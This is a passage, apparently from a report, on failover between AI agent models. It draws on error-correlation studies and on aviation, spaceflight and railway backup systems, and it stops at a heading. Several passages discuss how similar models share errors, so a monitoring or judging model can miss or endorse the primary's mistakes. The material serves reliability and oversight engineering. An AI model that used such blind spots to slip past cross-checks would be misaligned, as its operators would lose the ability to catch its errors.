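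### How often two models give the same wrong answer

An agent restoring a power network mostly makes decisions, so its work is more like answering questions than writing programs. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used several hundred models' published answers to multiple-choice questions to measure how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong.

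| Source of the answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |

On HuggingFace, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same basic architecture. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while raising one model's accuracy by one standard deviation added about 5.5. Two strong models from rival companies can therefore share more errors than two mediocre ones from the same company. In an extreme case, a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

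Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same effect of capability with a different measure, which corrects for the agreement that accuracy alone produces:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so accurate models look similar if similarity is measured only by how often they agree. Goel and colleagues used a measure that corrects for this. It also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model assigned to each option. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with other developers' models in the same group, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

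Goel and colleagues found that similarity between models was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that strong models don't agree simply because the questions they still get wrong are the hardest ones. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the agreement, since two accurate models will both be marked wrong wherever the key is wrong.

Agreement on wrong answers combines two things that matter differently after a cut-off. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, separate them. If at least one of two models is wrong, then

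P(both give the same wrong answer) = P(both are wrong) × P(same answer, if both are wrong)

The first factor, whether both models err on the same input, matters when a fallback takes over where the primary failed, because any wrong command can do harm. The second, whether they give the same wrong answer, matters when someone compares the models' answers to find mistakes, because matching answers raise no alarm. Kim and colleagues' 42% and 60% measure only the second factor.

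Tieman and Markou also tried to find dissimilar models without a graded test. They collected the answers of 38 models to 100 open-ended chat prompts and compressed each pair of answers together, because texts with a similar structure compress better together than apart. On all ten of their benchmarks, pairs of models whose answers had less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers, but the relationship was weak (an average correlation of −0.22 after adjustment for capability and for similarity of meaning). Choosing five voting models this way cut wrong majority answers from 12.7 to 11.4 per 100 questions. An operator could use the method to draw up a shortlist of fallbacks, but it is hardly enough for making the final choice.

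### Whether another model family helps

A model family is a series of models from one developer with a common design, such as Qwen or GPT-5. Several 2026 studies compare error correlations within and between families. A correlation of 0 means the models' errors are independent, and 1 means they make errors on exactly the same inputs. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models on a mixture of questions and on a harder set. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used reasoning problems, and *FORUM* (2026) had models locate objects in pictures. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether the model represents a claim as true.

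| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| *FORUM* | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one of two classifiers | 0.36 | 0.26 |

In every row, errors are less correlated between models from different families than within a family, but the correlation never comes close to zero. Other results suggest that the difference in family may not itself be the reason. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 models approve or reject claims, code and solutions to mathematical problems. After adjusting for capability and type of task, they found no clear effect of belonging to the same family, but a single model asked repeatedly made almost the same errors each time. In *Do More Roles or Larger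 Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's.

A lower correlation is also not the same as fewer joint failures. Gorbett and colleagues rewrite the covariance formula so that each model's error rate appears separately. If the models err with probabilities p1 and p2 and their errors have correlation ρ, then

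P(both wrong) = p1 × p2 + ρ × √(p1 × (1 − p1) × p2 × (1 − p2))

A more diverse partner lowers ρ, but if it is also less accurate, the total can rise. In the paper's data, with one classifier, two models from the same family both accepted 9.8% of false claims, and two from different families both accepted 8.9%. With the other classifier, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%, so pairing models from different families made no consistent difference. Individual pairs varied far more, from 0.5% to 29%, which is another reason to test the actual pair.

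The results from Gorbett and colleagues also show that a fallback's agreement with the primary is weak evidence that an answer is correct. On three of the datasets, between 8% and 37% of the statements that two models both accepted in their answers were false. Gorbett and colleagues suggest a check that needs no answer key. An operator could ask both models whether a statement is true, such as "breaker 14 must open before breaker 15", and separately ask about its opposite. If both models accept both statements, they certainly share an error. The check misses cases in which both models consistently choose the wrong statement, and these cases became more common when the researchers used better-trained classifiers.

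### Open answers and agent tasks

Most of these studies use multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, which may make joint failure look rarer than it is. Chen gave a large group of models the same graduate-level science questions with and without answer options. With options, at least one model answered each question correctly. Without them, there were 10 questions out of 79 that no model answered correctly. In a large group, some model will usually pick the right option by luck, but a free-form answer, such as an agent's next command, is harder to guess.

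Chen also tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and all 67 failed on the same 17. An operator who listed all of them as fallbacks would still have had no correct answer to those problems. For such a long list, the correlations between pairs understate the risk of joint failure. A statistical model fitted to them predicted that all 67 would fail together on only about seven problems. For one primary and one fallback, the pair's correlation and error rates are enough to calculate how often both fail.

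Of these experiments, *CoworkerBench* (2026) most closely resembles an agent's work. It measured how often each model completed each of 100 workplace tasks. Two models' success rates across the tasks had an average correlation of 0.37, after correction for random variation between runs. This correlation estimates how closely two models' difficulty functions agree. The match between a particular model and a particular task explained 36.5% of the variation in success, while the general difficulty of the task explained 24.2%. Agents therefore seem to differ in what they find hard, so choosing a fallback that is good at the job in question can help.

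Even so, diversity only made up for the second model's lower quality. One attempt by each of the two best models solved 79.5% of the tasks, while two attempts by the best one, Astra 6.2 max, solved 79.9%. All these attempts started from the beginning, so neither model had to finish the other's work.

### Choosing between a relative and a stranger

A smaller model from the primary's own family might continue its work more smoothly but repeat more of its mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues' formula gives a rough idea of how many more. Suppose the primary gets 5% of steps wrong and either fallback would get 10% wrong, with the correlations that Chen found for mixed questions. On the steps the primary gets wrong, a fallback from the same family would fail 79% of the time and one from another family 70%. The fallback from another family would lose this advantage if its overall error rate were above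 about 12.6%.

The advantage matters mainly when the primary is cut off because of input that is difficult for it, or when the fallback rechecks the primary's earlier steps. After an outage unrelated to the work, either fallback would get 10% of the remaining steps wrong. Using models from different companies also makes it less likely that a single outage, billing fault or government order will make both unavailable.

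The evidence that models from the same family work together more smoothly is weak. Khraishi and colleagues found that switching models within the GPT-5 family had an effect near zero when the models answered questions about a passage. On the benchmark with accumulating instructions, they found that GPT-5-nano gained more from taking over the conversations of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 (13.1 points) than those of GPT-5.2 (10.6 points). In programming, KC and Budathoki tested all nine combinations of three models from different developers as first and second model. In every combination, including those that crossed families, the second model needed fewer steps when it could read the full log. Models can evidently use the history left by a model from another family. The main advantages of staying within a family may be practical, such as a shared format for tool calls.

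Reading that history may also make an unrelated fallback model behave more like the primary. In *New Model, Old Habits*, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model that inherited the history of a much smaller Qwen model checked its work almost as little as the smaller model did. Similar shifts occurred between Qwen and Gemma. Error correlations measured on separate questions could therefore understate how many mistakes a fallback shares with the primary once it has read twenty steps of the primary's work.

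A fallback that does recheck those steps acts as a judge, and similarity to the primary distorts its judgement. Goel and colleagues had nine models grade the answers of 39 models without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy, which is a reason not to choose a fallback from the primary's family. Kim and colleagues found that any weak judge also underrates models more accurate than itself, because it can't recognise a right answer to a question it would get wrong. A weak fallback, whether or not it comes from the primary's family, might therefore undo the primary's decision to swap steps 27 and 31 and restore the written order.

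No study seems to have measured both how smoothly one model takes over from another and how often the same two models make the same errors. Khraishi and colleagues already have much of the data. Their published switch effects show how well each pair works together. Each model also handled every conversation alone, so the individual scores would show which pairs fail on the same conversations. To learn whether related models overlook each other's mistakes, researchers would also have to plant a known error in the first half of a task and count how often each fallback model corrects it.

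## Aircraft: dissimilar backups, simpler control modes and accidents at the switch

A standby flight computer must take over instantly without upsetting the aircraft, and it should not contain the fault that stopped the computer it replaces. Airbus makes the standby simpler than the primary, so after some failures the aircraft keeps flying with less capable control, as an agent keeps working on a fallback model. Accident investigators have documented what can go wrong when this happens in more detail than anyone has for AI agents.

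### Two kinds of flight computer

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's stick sends an electrical signal to a computer, which works out how far to move each control surface on the wings and tail. The Airbus A320, in service since 1988, has five such computers and can fly safely on any one of them. *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft* (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001) explains that the computers are of two types, which different teams designed and built using different microprocessors and functional specifications. The larger A330 and A340 follow the same principle, with three primary and two secondary computers.

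Each computer has a command channel, which calculates the orders to the control surfaces, and a monitoring channel, which checks them using its own processor and software. If the two disagree by more than a set threshold for long enough, the computer disconnects itself and the next one takes over. The threshold has to be high enough to allow for small differences in sensors and timing, but low enough that the aircraft can tolerate any error that gets through. This design catches a computer that is running normally but giving wrong orders, which an agent's failover usually misses.

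According to Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the secondary computers are more robust because they have fewer functions and looser requirements for passenger comfort than the primary ones. Airbus divides the work so that every computer always controls something, and keeps the standby functions powered so that hidden faults are found early. The operator of an AI agent could copy this by giving the fallback model a share of the routine work every day.

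Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which having two types of computer helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type overheated, because a batch contained a component that could not withstand the specified temperatures. On an A340, an unusual fault in a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases, identical spares would probably have failed too. But these were hardware faults, so they don't show that separately written software has ever saved an Airbus.

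Dissimilarity can also disappear unintentionally. As the number of electronics suppliers fell, two design teams that chose their parts independently became more likely to choose the same ones. Airbus now has the teams agree on different parts. An operator who picks fallback models from two companies should likewise check whether both companies rent the same data centres.

### Normal, alternate and direct law

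A control law is the rule that turns stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. In normal law, the computers also keep the aircraft within limits that the pilot cannot override. On the A320, for example, they stop the nose from rising more than 30 degrees or dropping more than 15. According to Airbus' *Safety innovation 7 flight envelope protection* (2023), such protections are standard on all the company's later aircraft.

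The most important limit is on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it becomes too large, the wing stalls, losing much of its lift. The table describes the laws on the A330.

| Law | What the stick controls | Stalling | Other protections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | How hard the aircraft pulls up or pushes down, and how fast it rolls | Impossible, even with the stick fully back | All |
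| Alternate 1 | The same | Possible, with a warning | Some |
| Alternate 2 | The same in pitch, but the roll surfaces directly | Possible, with a warning | Fewer, depending on the failure |
| Direct | All surfaces directly | Possible, with a warning | None |

The computers switch to a simpler control mode when their data appear unreliable. The A330 has three units that measure airspeed, and the computers normally use the middle value. If one unit's reading differs too much from the others, they ignore it and average the remaining two. If those two disagree, the computers cannot determine which is correct, so they reject both and switch to alternate 2. They also switch to alternate 2 if the speed they are using falls by more than 30 knots in one second, because no airliner slows down that fast.

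When the computers lose the information they need to enforce a limit properly, they only warn the crew instead. Briere and colleagues describe three levels of alert and give the loss of flight protections as an example of the middle level, an amber caution that informs the pilot but calls for no immediate action. That is reasonable on a calm flight, when an intact aircraft in alternate law flies much as before.

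### Boeing's different chips

Boeing's 777 has three identical flight computers, each containing three "lanes" built around processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD. All the lanes run software written in Ada, but each type of processor needs its own compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions. Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp (2023), in *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure*, conclude that the lanes differ mainly in their processors and compilers, and little in their software design.

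Boeing had tried to have separate teams write the software for the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's controls. The teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence, according to an article by the Boeing engineer Bob Yeh that Ashmore and colleagues cite. The programmers in NASA's experiment, who asked 200 questions, had the same difficulty. If a specification is unclear, teams either guess, often in the same way, or ask and get the same answer.

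Boeing's design protects against a bad chip or compiler, but an error in the requirements can affect all nine lanes. It resembles running one AI model on two companies' clouds, which helps if one cloud has an outage but not if an order removes the model everywhere, as happened in June 2026. Using a different model as the fallback is closer to the Airbus design. Neither manufacturer put a figure on the benefit of diversity. Airbus did not treat diversity as a reason to relax its software standards, which was wise because independently written programs often fail together.

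### The Space Shuttle's fifth computer

The Space Shuttle had five identical computers. Four ran the same primary software, written by IBM, and compared results. This guarded against broken hardware, but a single programming error could have stopped all four at once and left the crew unable to steer. So in 1976 NASA decided to put different software, written by Rockwell, on the fifth. The two companies worked far apart and used different operating systems, but they shared the requirements, the programming language and the compiler. *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World* (Garman, 1981) gives an insider's account.

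The backup kept up with the flight by monitoring the data that the primary computers fetched from the sensors. It could therefore track the situation itself, without depending on a summary from software that might be failing. If the primaries fetched data at an unexpected moment, the backup ignored everything on that connection, so that a fault in the primaries could not spread to it.

Once the primary systems failed, the backup stopped receiving data from them and its information soon went out of date. NASA therefore trained the astronauts to decide quickly whether to switch to the backup. They could not switch back, so the usual advice in doubtful cases was to stay with the primary.

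On April 10, 1981, about 20 minutes before the Shuttle was due to make its first flight, the crew and technicians turned on the backup computer and it failed to synchronise. NASA records that it could not communicate with two of the four primary computers. The fault was in the primary software, though everyone suspected the backup because the primary software had been running perfectly for almost 30 hours.

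When the first computer starts up, it calculates when to begin its repeating tasks, which requires the current time. It normally reads the time from a list of upcoming tasks, because the four computers would get slightly different times from a clock. At the first start the list should be empty, so the computer may use the clock. Two years before the launch, a programmer made a change that put an entry on the list. A year later, another change moved that entry slightly further into the future. From then on, there was a 1 in 67 chance that the computer would treat its start time as already past and postpone almost all of its tasks by one cycle.

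A few tasks stayed on the original schedule, including one that fetched commands sent from the ground. The backup registered these fetches as a cycle early, so it stopped listening, as its designers had intended. Restarting the computers cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew two days later.

The primary worked perfectly well despite this fault, which caused problems only for the backup. Engineers testing the primary alone could have found it only by comparing the timing of its tasks with that of the telemetry, the stream of measurements sent to the ground. Most simulations also skipped the full start-up to save money. The fault had apparently appeared in a laboratory four months earlier, but the testers could not repeat it. Engineers who change an agent's harness could break the fallback in the same way, for instance by altering the format of a log that the primary no longer reads. The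 simplest way to find such a fault is to test the failover itself from a cold start.

Garman also acknowledged that the backup made the whole system more complex, and that people on the project still argued over whether the Shuttle was any more reliable with the backup than with the primary software alone.

### Taking over without a jolt

Control engineers call a switch that causes no sudden change a bumpless transfer. The difficulty comes from the controller's memory. A typical controller reacts to the current error, the difference between the desired value and the measured one, and adds a term M that it has built up from past errors:

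output = K × error + M

Suppose the primary controller is holding a valve 60% open and the current error is 2 degrees. If the standby has K = 5 and has never been in control, its M is 0. On taking over it would set the valve to 5 × 2 + 0 = 10%, a violent change. To prevent this, engineers set the standby's memory before the switch so that both outputs agree:

M of the standby = output of the primary − K of the standby × error

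Here M must be 60 − 10 = 50. The standby then starts at 60% and moves gradually from there. It has to keep updating M while the primary works, since a sudden failure may leave no output to copy. Airbus achieves a similar result when one flight computer takes over from another. Traverse and colleagues write that a standby becomes active "without a jerk or with a limited jerk" on the control surfaces.

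Matching the standby's output to the primary's makes the switch smooth, but it also carries over any error in that output. If the valve should have been at 30% and the primary had set it elsewhere, the standby starts at the wrong setting and needs time to correct it.

A language model has no M that an engineer can set. The harness can give a fallback the transcript, but nobody can calculate what text would make its next command match the primary's. An operator could borrow the Shuttle's method instead. The fallback would read every result as it arrives and propose each next step, while the harness carried out only the primary's commands. Frequent disagreement would be a sign that a failover at that moment would change the course of the work. This costs about as much as running both models all the time. The comparison would also have missed the most dangerous difference in the power network,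 because after step 20 the two models still agree on what to do next, and the swap of steps 27 and 31 shows only when they reach step 27.

### Handing over while recovery is still possible

A switch to a backup must be early enough as well as smooth. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller normally runs the system while a simple, well-understood one stands by. A monitor hands control to the simple controller while it can still recover the system. ASTM International, a standards organisation, later published F3269, a practice for aircraft that uses the same idea under the name run-time assurance.

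The monitor relies on the recoverable set, R. It contains every state from which the simple controller can keep the system within its safety limits from then on. If the system is in state x and the complex controller proposes command u, the monitor allows the command only if

f(x, u, w) is in R for every possible disturbance w

where f gives the state at the next check. The system must also stay within its limits until then. If the condition fails, the monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over immediately, while the system is still in R.

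Suppose a transformer must stay below 110 °C and can heat up by at most 3 degrees a minute. The simple controller cools it by disconnecting part of the load, but this takes two minutes to have any effect. The transformer could heat up by 6 degrees in that time, so the recoverable set ends at 104 °C. If the monitor checks once a minute, the temperature could rise another 3 degrees between checks, so the monitor has to act at 101 °C. Even a stop routine with no bugs would act too late if it waited until 110 °C.

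Enforcing this condition at every step also protects against an unexpected cut-off, because the system is always in a state that the simple controller can handle. The simple controller can therefore take over at any moment, provided neither it nor the monitor depends on whatever failed.

Nobody can yet calculate a recoverable set for a fallback that is a language model. The method needs a description of the state, usually a short list of numbers, and equations for how it changes. But an agent's state includes a long text, files and whatever its commands have set in motion elsewhere. The method also needs a firm limit on what the fallback will do from each state, and a model may respond differently to the same text. Finally, somebody has to write down all the safety limits, and "Never energise a line where a crew is working" can't be one of them if the control system has no record of where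 the crew is. For a half-restored network the set might even be empty, meaning the fallback could not guarantee safety from any state.

As a weaker substitute, the operator could test the fallback by running it repeatedly in a simulator from a given point in the procedure. By the earlier calculation, about 460 successes in a row would give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 attempts from that point, but this might not hold if the network were in a slightly different condition. The detector that learned to recognise when a weaker model could finish a programming task is another rough substitute. For physical limits such as the transformer's maximum temperature, engineers can calculate the set exactly, and a simple controller can enforce the limit whichever model is running the procedure.

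### Air France 447

On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, France's air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The aircraft had three separate systems for calculating its speed, but all their probes flew through the same ice.

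The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10:05 | The autopilot disconnects, followed by the automatic engine control. The co-pilot who is flying takes over and raises the nose. The left speed display drops from about 275 knots to 60, and the law changes from normal to alternate. |
| 2:10:16 | The other co-pilot says that they have lost the speeds, and mentions alternate law. |
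| 2:10:36 | The left display is correct again after 29 seconds. The aircraft has climbed about 2,000 feet and lost about 50 knots. |
| 2:10:51 | The stall warning begins to sound continuously. The flying co-pilot applies full thrust and pulls the nose up. |
| About 2:11:42 | The captain returns. The stall warning stops, although the aircraft is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. |
| 2:14:28 | The recording ends. |

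The speed data were wrong for only about a minute. By the time all the displays agreed again, the co-pilot who was flying had put the aircraft into a steep climb that used up its speed. The stall protection stayed off even after the correct data returned.

The crew was surprised. Both co-pilots had practised stalls only at low altitude, in exercises where they expected the warning, and airline training included no manual flying at cruising altitude. The change of law also altered how the aircraft responded in roll but not in pitch, so roll needed constant correction in the turbulence while pitch needed almost none. The flying co-pilot moved the stick from side to side, almost to its stops, while pulling it back. The BEA thinks difficulty in combining the two kinds of control may have contributed.

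In normal law, a pilot can hold the stick fully back without stalling the aircraft, but with that protection lost, the same action was fatal. The other co-pilot did announce alternate law, but the one flying may not have grasped what it meant. The BEA suggests that he may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, which would have made the stall warning seem false. The message on the screen was little help, because it announced lost protections for every kind of alternate law, even though some protections remained. A notice that an agent is now running on Opus 4.8 has the same weakness, because it does not list what the operator can no longer rely on.

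Other equipment worked as designed but made things worse. Below 60 knots, the computers treat the angle of attack as invalid and silence the stall warning. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed readings became valid and the warning started again. The flight director, a pair of lines on the display that show the pilot where to steer, had disappeared when the speed readings disagreed. Once two of them matched, it came back without the crew requesting it, but in a different mode, and at times the lines indicated that the nose should go up. The BEA considers it likely that the co-pilot tried to follow them.

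A bumpless transfer can preserve a setting that was only meant to be temporary, as happened with the engines. When the automatic engine control disconnects, thrust stays at its last value. The crew had chosen a lower speed shortly before, so thrust stayed at 84%, which was right for slowing down but below the 95% needed for level flight. The crew corrected it after about 13 seconds, and it probably did less harm than the climb, but in the power network, the temporary breaker positions could cause a fallback to make errors for much longer.

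The captain then became a second fallback. He arrived about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, when the aircraft was still near its cruising height but falling fast. The co-pilots told him they had lost control and had tried everything. He needed to know the order of events, but the BEA found that urgency and stress kept him from asking. A fallback model that receives only the current state of the files similarly doesn't know the order of events that led to it.

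We can't tell from one accident how much surprise mattered compared with the lost protection. Losing the protection does not by itself cause a crash. In July 2026, a British Airways A320 flying to London lost an air-data unit, changed to alternate law and gave two stall warnings, according to MiGFlug's *A Sensor Failure Stripped an A320's Stall Protection*, a commercial blog post. The crew landed safely. On Flight 447, the storm clouds that brought the ice that caused the cut-off also brought turbulence, which made the takeover harder. The probability of a cut-off and the difficulty for the fallback, both terms in the earlier formula, therefore rose together.

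### When the backup is a copy

The loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket, on flight 501, is a simpler case because the rocket had no crew to surprise and no weaker mode to fall back on. It shows the effect of a shared fault almost in isolation. On June 4, 1996, the rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. Two units with identical hardware and software measured its motion in parallel, and both had to store a number too large for the space the program had set aside for it. Ashmore and colleagues describe how the active unit shut down by design, but the backup had already shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier.

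The inquiry board, chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, traced the software to the Ariane 4. That rocket gained horizontal speed more slowly, so the number had always stayed small enough. The specification for the reused unit did not include the Ariane 5's flight path. This was a specification gap in the sense used here, because the program depended on a limit that the new rocket's requirements never mentioned. The calculation that failed was not needed after lift-off. Shutting down would have been the right response to a broken component, because the other unit would still have worked, but the programming error was in both units, so this response guaranteed the loss of both.

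After the shutdown, the main computer received diagnostic data from the failed unit, interpreted them as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to one side. The same mistake could happen if an agent's harness passed an error message to the next model as an equipment reading.

Identical backups have failed in sequence on an airliner as well. On June 14, 2020, a China Airlines A330 lost all three primary flight computers almost as it touched down in Taipei. According to the Aviation Safety Network's summary of the Taiwanese investigation, the command and monitoring channels in each computer were running slightly out of step. The pilot was pressing the rudder pedals as the computers changed from the flight law to the ground law, and the two channels in the first computer calculated rudder orders that differed by more than the threshold, so it disconnected itself. Control passed to the second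 computer and then the third, which were also out of step and disconnected in the same way.

The monitors meant to catch errors had caused the failure, and no equipment was broken. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights without another known case. The aircraft lost its automatic brakes, its thrust reversers and the wing panels that help slow it down. The crew braked by foot and stopped only about 30 feet before the end of the runway, and nobody was hurt. Unlike the Ariane, the aircraft still had a control that did not depend on the failed computers.

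Two copies of an AI model are not quite as alike as two copies of a flight program, because a model can vary its answers. But in the committee experiments, a single model asked repeatedly made almost the same errors each time. Passing a failed request to another copy of the same model is therefore a good response to a server fault, but it is unlikely to help if the model misinterpreted the request.

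### Few modes, certified software and trained crews

Airbus has only a handful of control laws, so it can define what each one does. Engineers test every law and the changes between them in simulators and in flight, and authorities examine the evidence before the aircraft carries passengers. Combinations of equipment failures that could cause a catastrophe must have a probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. An agent's fallback model has no comparable list of modes. It may behave differently with every prompt and tool, and a provider can change it, or replace it without telling the user, after the operator has finished testing.

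Pilots train on each type of aircraft and return to the simulator regularly. The captain of Flight 447 and the more experienced co-pilot had both practised flying in alternate law, but the crew still lost control within about a minute. An operator alerted that an agent has changed models will usually have had no such training and may not have been watching the work.

The comparison also favours the agent in some ways. An aircraft at cruising height can't pause, but the network's operator can often wait a few minutes between switching steps if the network is stable. That would be enough time to read the breaker positions and ask why the order of steps had changed. A fallback model can also rehearse a failover thousands of times without knowing which exercise comes next. The BEA found that pilots are hard to surprise in training because they come to recognise the scenarios.

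Aviation engineers have not settled how to apply their own methods to AI. Traverse (2026), in *The Past Shapes the Future*, sketches three roles for AI in a cockpit: an adviser, a virtual co-pilot that would take over if the pilots were incapacitated, and a "savior" that invents a solution when nothing else has worked. For the virtual co-pilot, Traverse suggests limits on what the system may do. The slides also list a vote among several systems and the second-highest level of software assurance, each followed by a question mark.

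## Railways: stopping as the default, and working in degraded modes

A train that loses its signalling can usually stop, whereas an aircraft that loses a flight computer has to keep flying. The train's brakes hold it in place, and the signals behind it should keep other trains away. Railway engineers therefore design equipment so that most failures stop trains. Moving again before anyone has repaired the fault is harder. The railway then works in a degraded mode, a defined way of operating with fewer protections than normal.

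### How a railway fails towards stopping

The classic example is the track circuit, which sends a small current through the rails to a relay. While the current flows, the relay allows a green signal. When a train's wheels short the circuit, the relay drops out and the signal turns red. Engineers call this design fail-safe because its most common faults, such as a broken wire or a flat battery, also turn the signal red, even though this stops trains that could safely have gone on.

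A computer does not naturally fail in one direction, because a faulty one can produce a green signal as easily as a red one. Railways therefore use several computers and compare their outputs. In a two-out-of-two system, both computers must agree before a signal can clear. In a two-out-of-three system, any two are enough, and the system usually shuts out the third if it disagrees. Suppose each computer gives a wrong output with probability p, independently of the others, and that wrong outputs always match, which is the worst case.

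Two out of two: wrong output gets through = p², needless stop = 2p × (1 − p)

Two out of three: wrong output gets through = 3p² × (1 − p) + p³

If p is 1 in 10,000, the pair lets a wrong output through once in 100 million cycles and stops the trains about once in 5,000 cycles. The trio lets wrong outputs through three times as often, but one faulty computer no longer stops the trains, so the third computer improves punctuality rather than safety. If all the computers run the same program, comparing their outputs also misses programming errors.

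Two language models could check each other's commands in the same way, if both were available. With the difficulty function used earlier, requiring agreement would cut wrong commands from 0.4% of steps to at most 0.09%, but it would block 0.6% of steps. Over twenty independent steps, the chance of at least one stop would be about 12%. Requiring agreement is worthwhile only if the operation can stop at any step where the models disagree.

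The European standard EN 50129 requires a safety case for signalling electronics, which is a documented argument that the system is safe enough. It includes evidence about how the supplier managed the work, what happens when parts fail and which conditions users must observe. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a 2019 report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), describes three kinds of safety case, which cover a reusable product, a type of application and a particular installation. The strictest safety level allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a billion hours.

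### What a train may do without full supervision

The European Train Control System (ETCS) can replace trackside signals with a display in the cab. A control centre sends each train a movement authority, which is permission to run to a certain point, along with the speed limits on the way. The onboard computer brakes the train if the driver doesn't. When some of this information is missing, the train can run in other modes. The speeds in the table are the standard's default values, which each country can change.

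| Mode | When it applies | What the equipment still enforces | What passes to people | Default limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full supervision | The train has an authority and complete track data | All speed limits, and braking before the authority ends | Driving within the limits shown | The line's own |
| On sight | The track ahead may be occupied | A low speed limit, and braking before the authority ends | Looking out for trains and obstacles | 30 km/h |
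| Staff responsible | The train has no authority, for instance after a start-up or a failure | A low speed limit, sometimes a maximum distance, and stops at certain markers | Making sure that the route is clear and the points are set | 40 km/h |
| Trip | The train has passed the end of its authority | Emergency braking to a standstill | Finding out what happened before moving again | 0 |

The low limit in on-sight running lets the driver do the missing check by eye. A train's stopping distance is

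d = v × r + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, r the driver's reaction time and a the rate of braking. With a reaction time of two seconds and braking at 1 metre per second squared, a train needs about 51 metres to stop from 30 km/h and 1,077 metres from 160 km/h. A driver can often see 51 metres of track but rarely a kilometre. Slowing an agent down helps in the same way only if somebody uses the extra time to check each step.

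The default speed limit is higher in staff-responsible running, although the equipment checks less. This is presumably because the signaller should already have confirmed the route.

A movement authority also limits the damage when the radio fails. The train can't go beyond the point it already has permission to reach, and a country can configure trains to brake after a set time without contact. An agent's permissions usually have no such end point.

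### The Cambrian line: a restart that lost the exceptions

The Cambrian lines in Wales have used ETCS since 2011, as Britain's pilot installation. In October 2017 they had seven temporary speed restrictions, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. No trackside signs marked the restrictions, so the cab display was meant to show them.

Two computers handled the temporary speed restrictions. The radio block centre sent trains their movement authorities. A separate server stored the restrictions, passed them to the block centre and showed the signallers which ones were in force. Restarting the block centre erased the temporary restrictions from its memory but not the permanent speed limits, so the server had to send the temporary ones again each time.

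In the account RAIB considers most likely, the trouble began with a failover to a standby, which copied the server's database every five seconds. An entry in the database became corrupted, and when the standby took over and read it, the part of the program that linked the block centre with the signallers' screen stopped running. Nobody could have noticed the fault from how the trains ran, because the block centre still had the right restrictions in its memory and kept sending them.

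Just after 11 pm on October 19, the block centre detected a conflict over a train's authority and restarted itself. Its designers had intended this as the safe response, and the three trains on the line got no new authorities until the restart was over. But the restart also erased the temporary restrictions, and the server did not send them again.

Before releasing the trains, the signallers had to compare the restrictions on their screen with a printed list. The screen still showed the data from before the restart, so it matched the list, and the same fault stopped an automatic check from blocking the release button. Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. The fourth went through a 30 km/h restriction near a level crossing at about 80 km/h. Its driver reported the fault, and nobody was hurt.

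The links to the block centre and to the screen each had a half-second check that would have raised an alarm if that link had failed, but nothing monitored the part of the program between them. An error message would have appeared briefly on a terminal in an equipment room where nobody normally works, and the signallers' training did not cover it.

The designers had relied on the signallers' check because the server alone met only the second of four safety levels, and the railway needed the fourth. The check was useful only if the screen got its data by a different route from the one that loaded the block centre. No requirements document contained that condition. Engineers in France wrote the software requirements and a team in Spain wrote the program, and RAIB thinks the Spanish team probably didn't know about the condition.

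The safety case did not reveal the gap, partly because it relied on work for a French high-speed line that was to use the same server. The French project later moved its restrictions to permanent memory so that its signallers wouldn't need maintenance staff to confirm them after every restart. The change also happened to remove the danger. The independent assessor of the Welsh system had accepted a review of the French system that was done before this change.

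Like a temporary restriction, the swap of steps 27 and 31 is an exception that can be lost while the permanent rules survive. If it is lost and the operator checks the fallback's work against a status summary from before the failover, everything may still match, as it did in Wales. Network Rail, which owns the line, eventually had staff restart the block centre a second time and confirm the upload from a separate data logger. The regulator closed the recommendation for a technical fix only in March 2024, as Stewart (2024) informed the investigators in *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*.

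### Wenzhou: one train in restricted running, the next on a green signal

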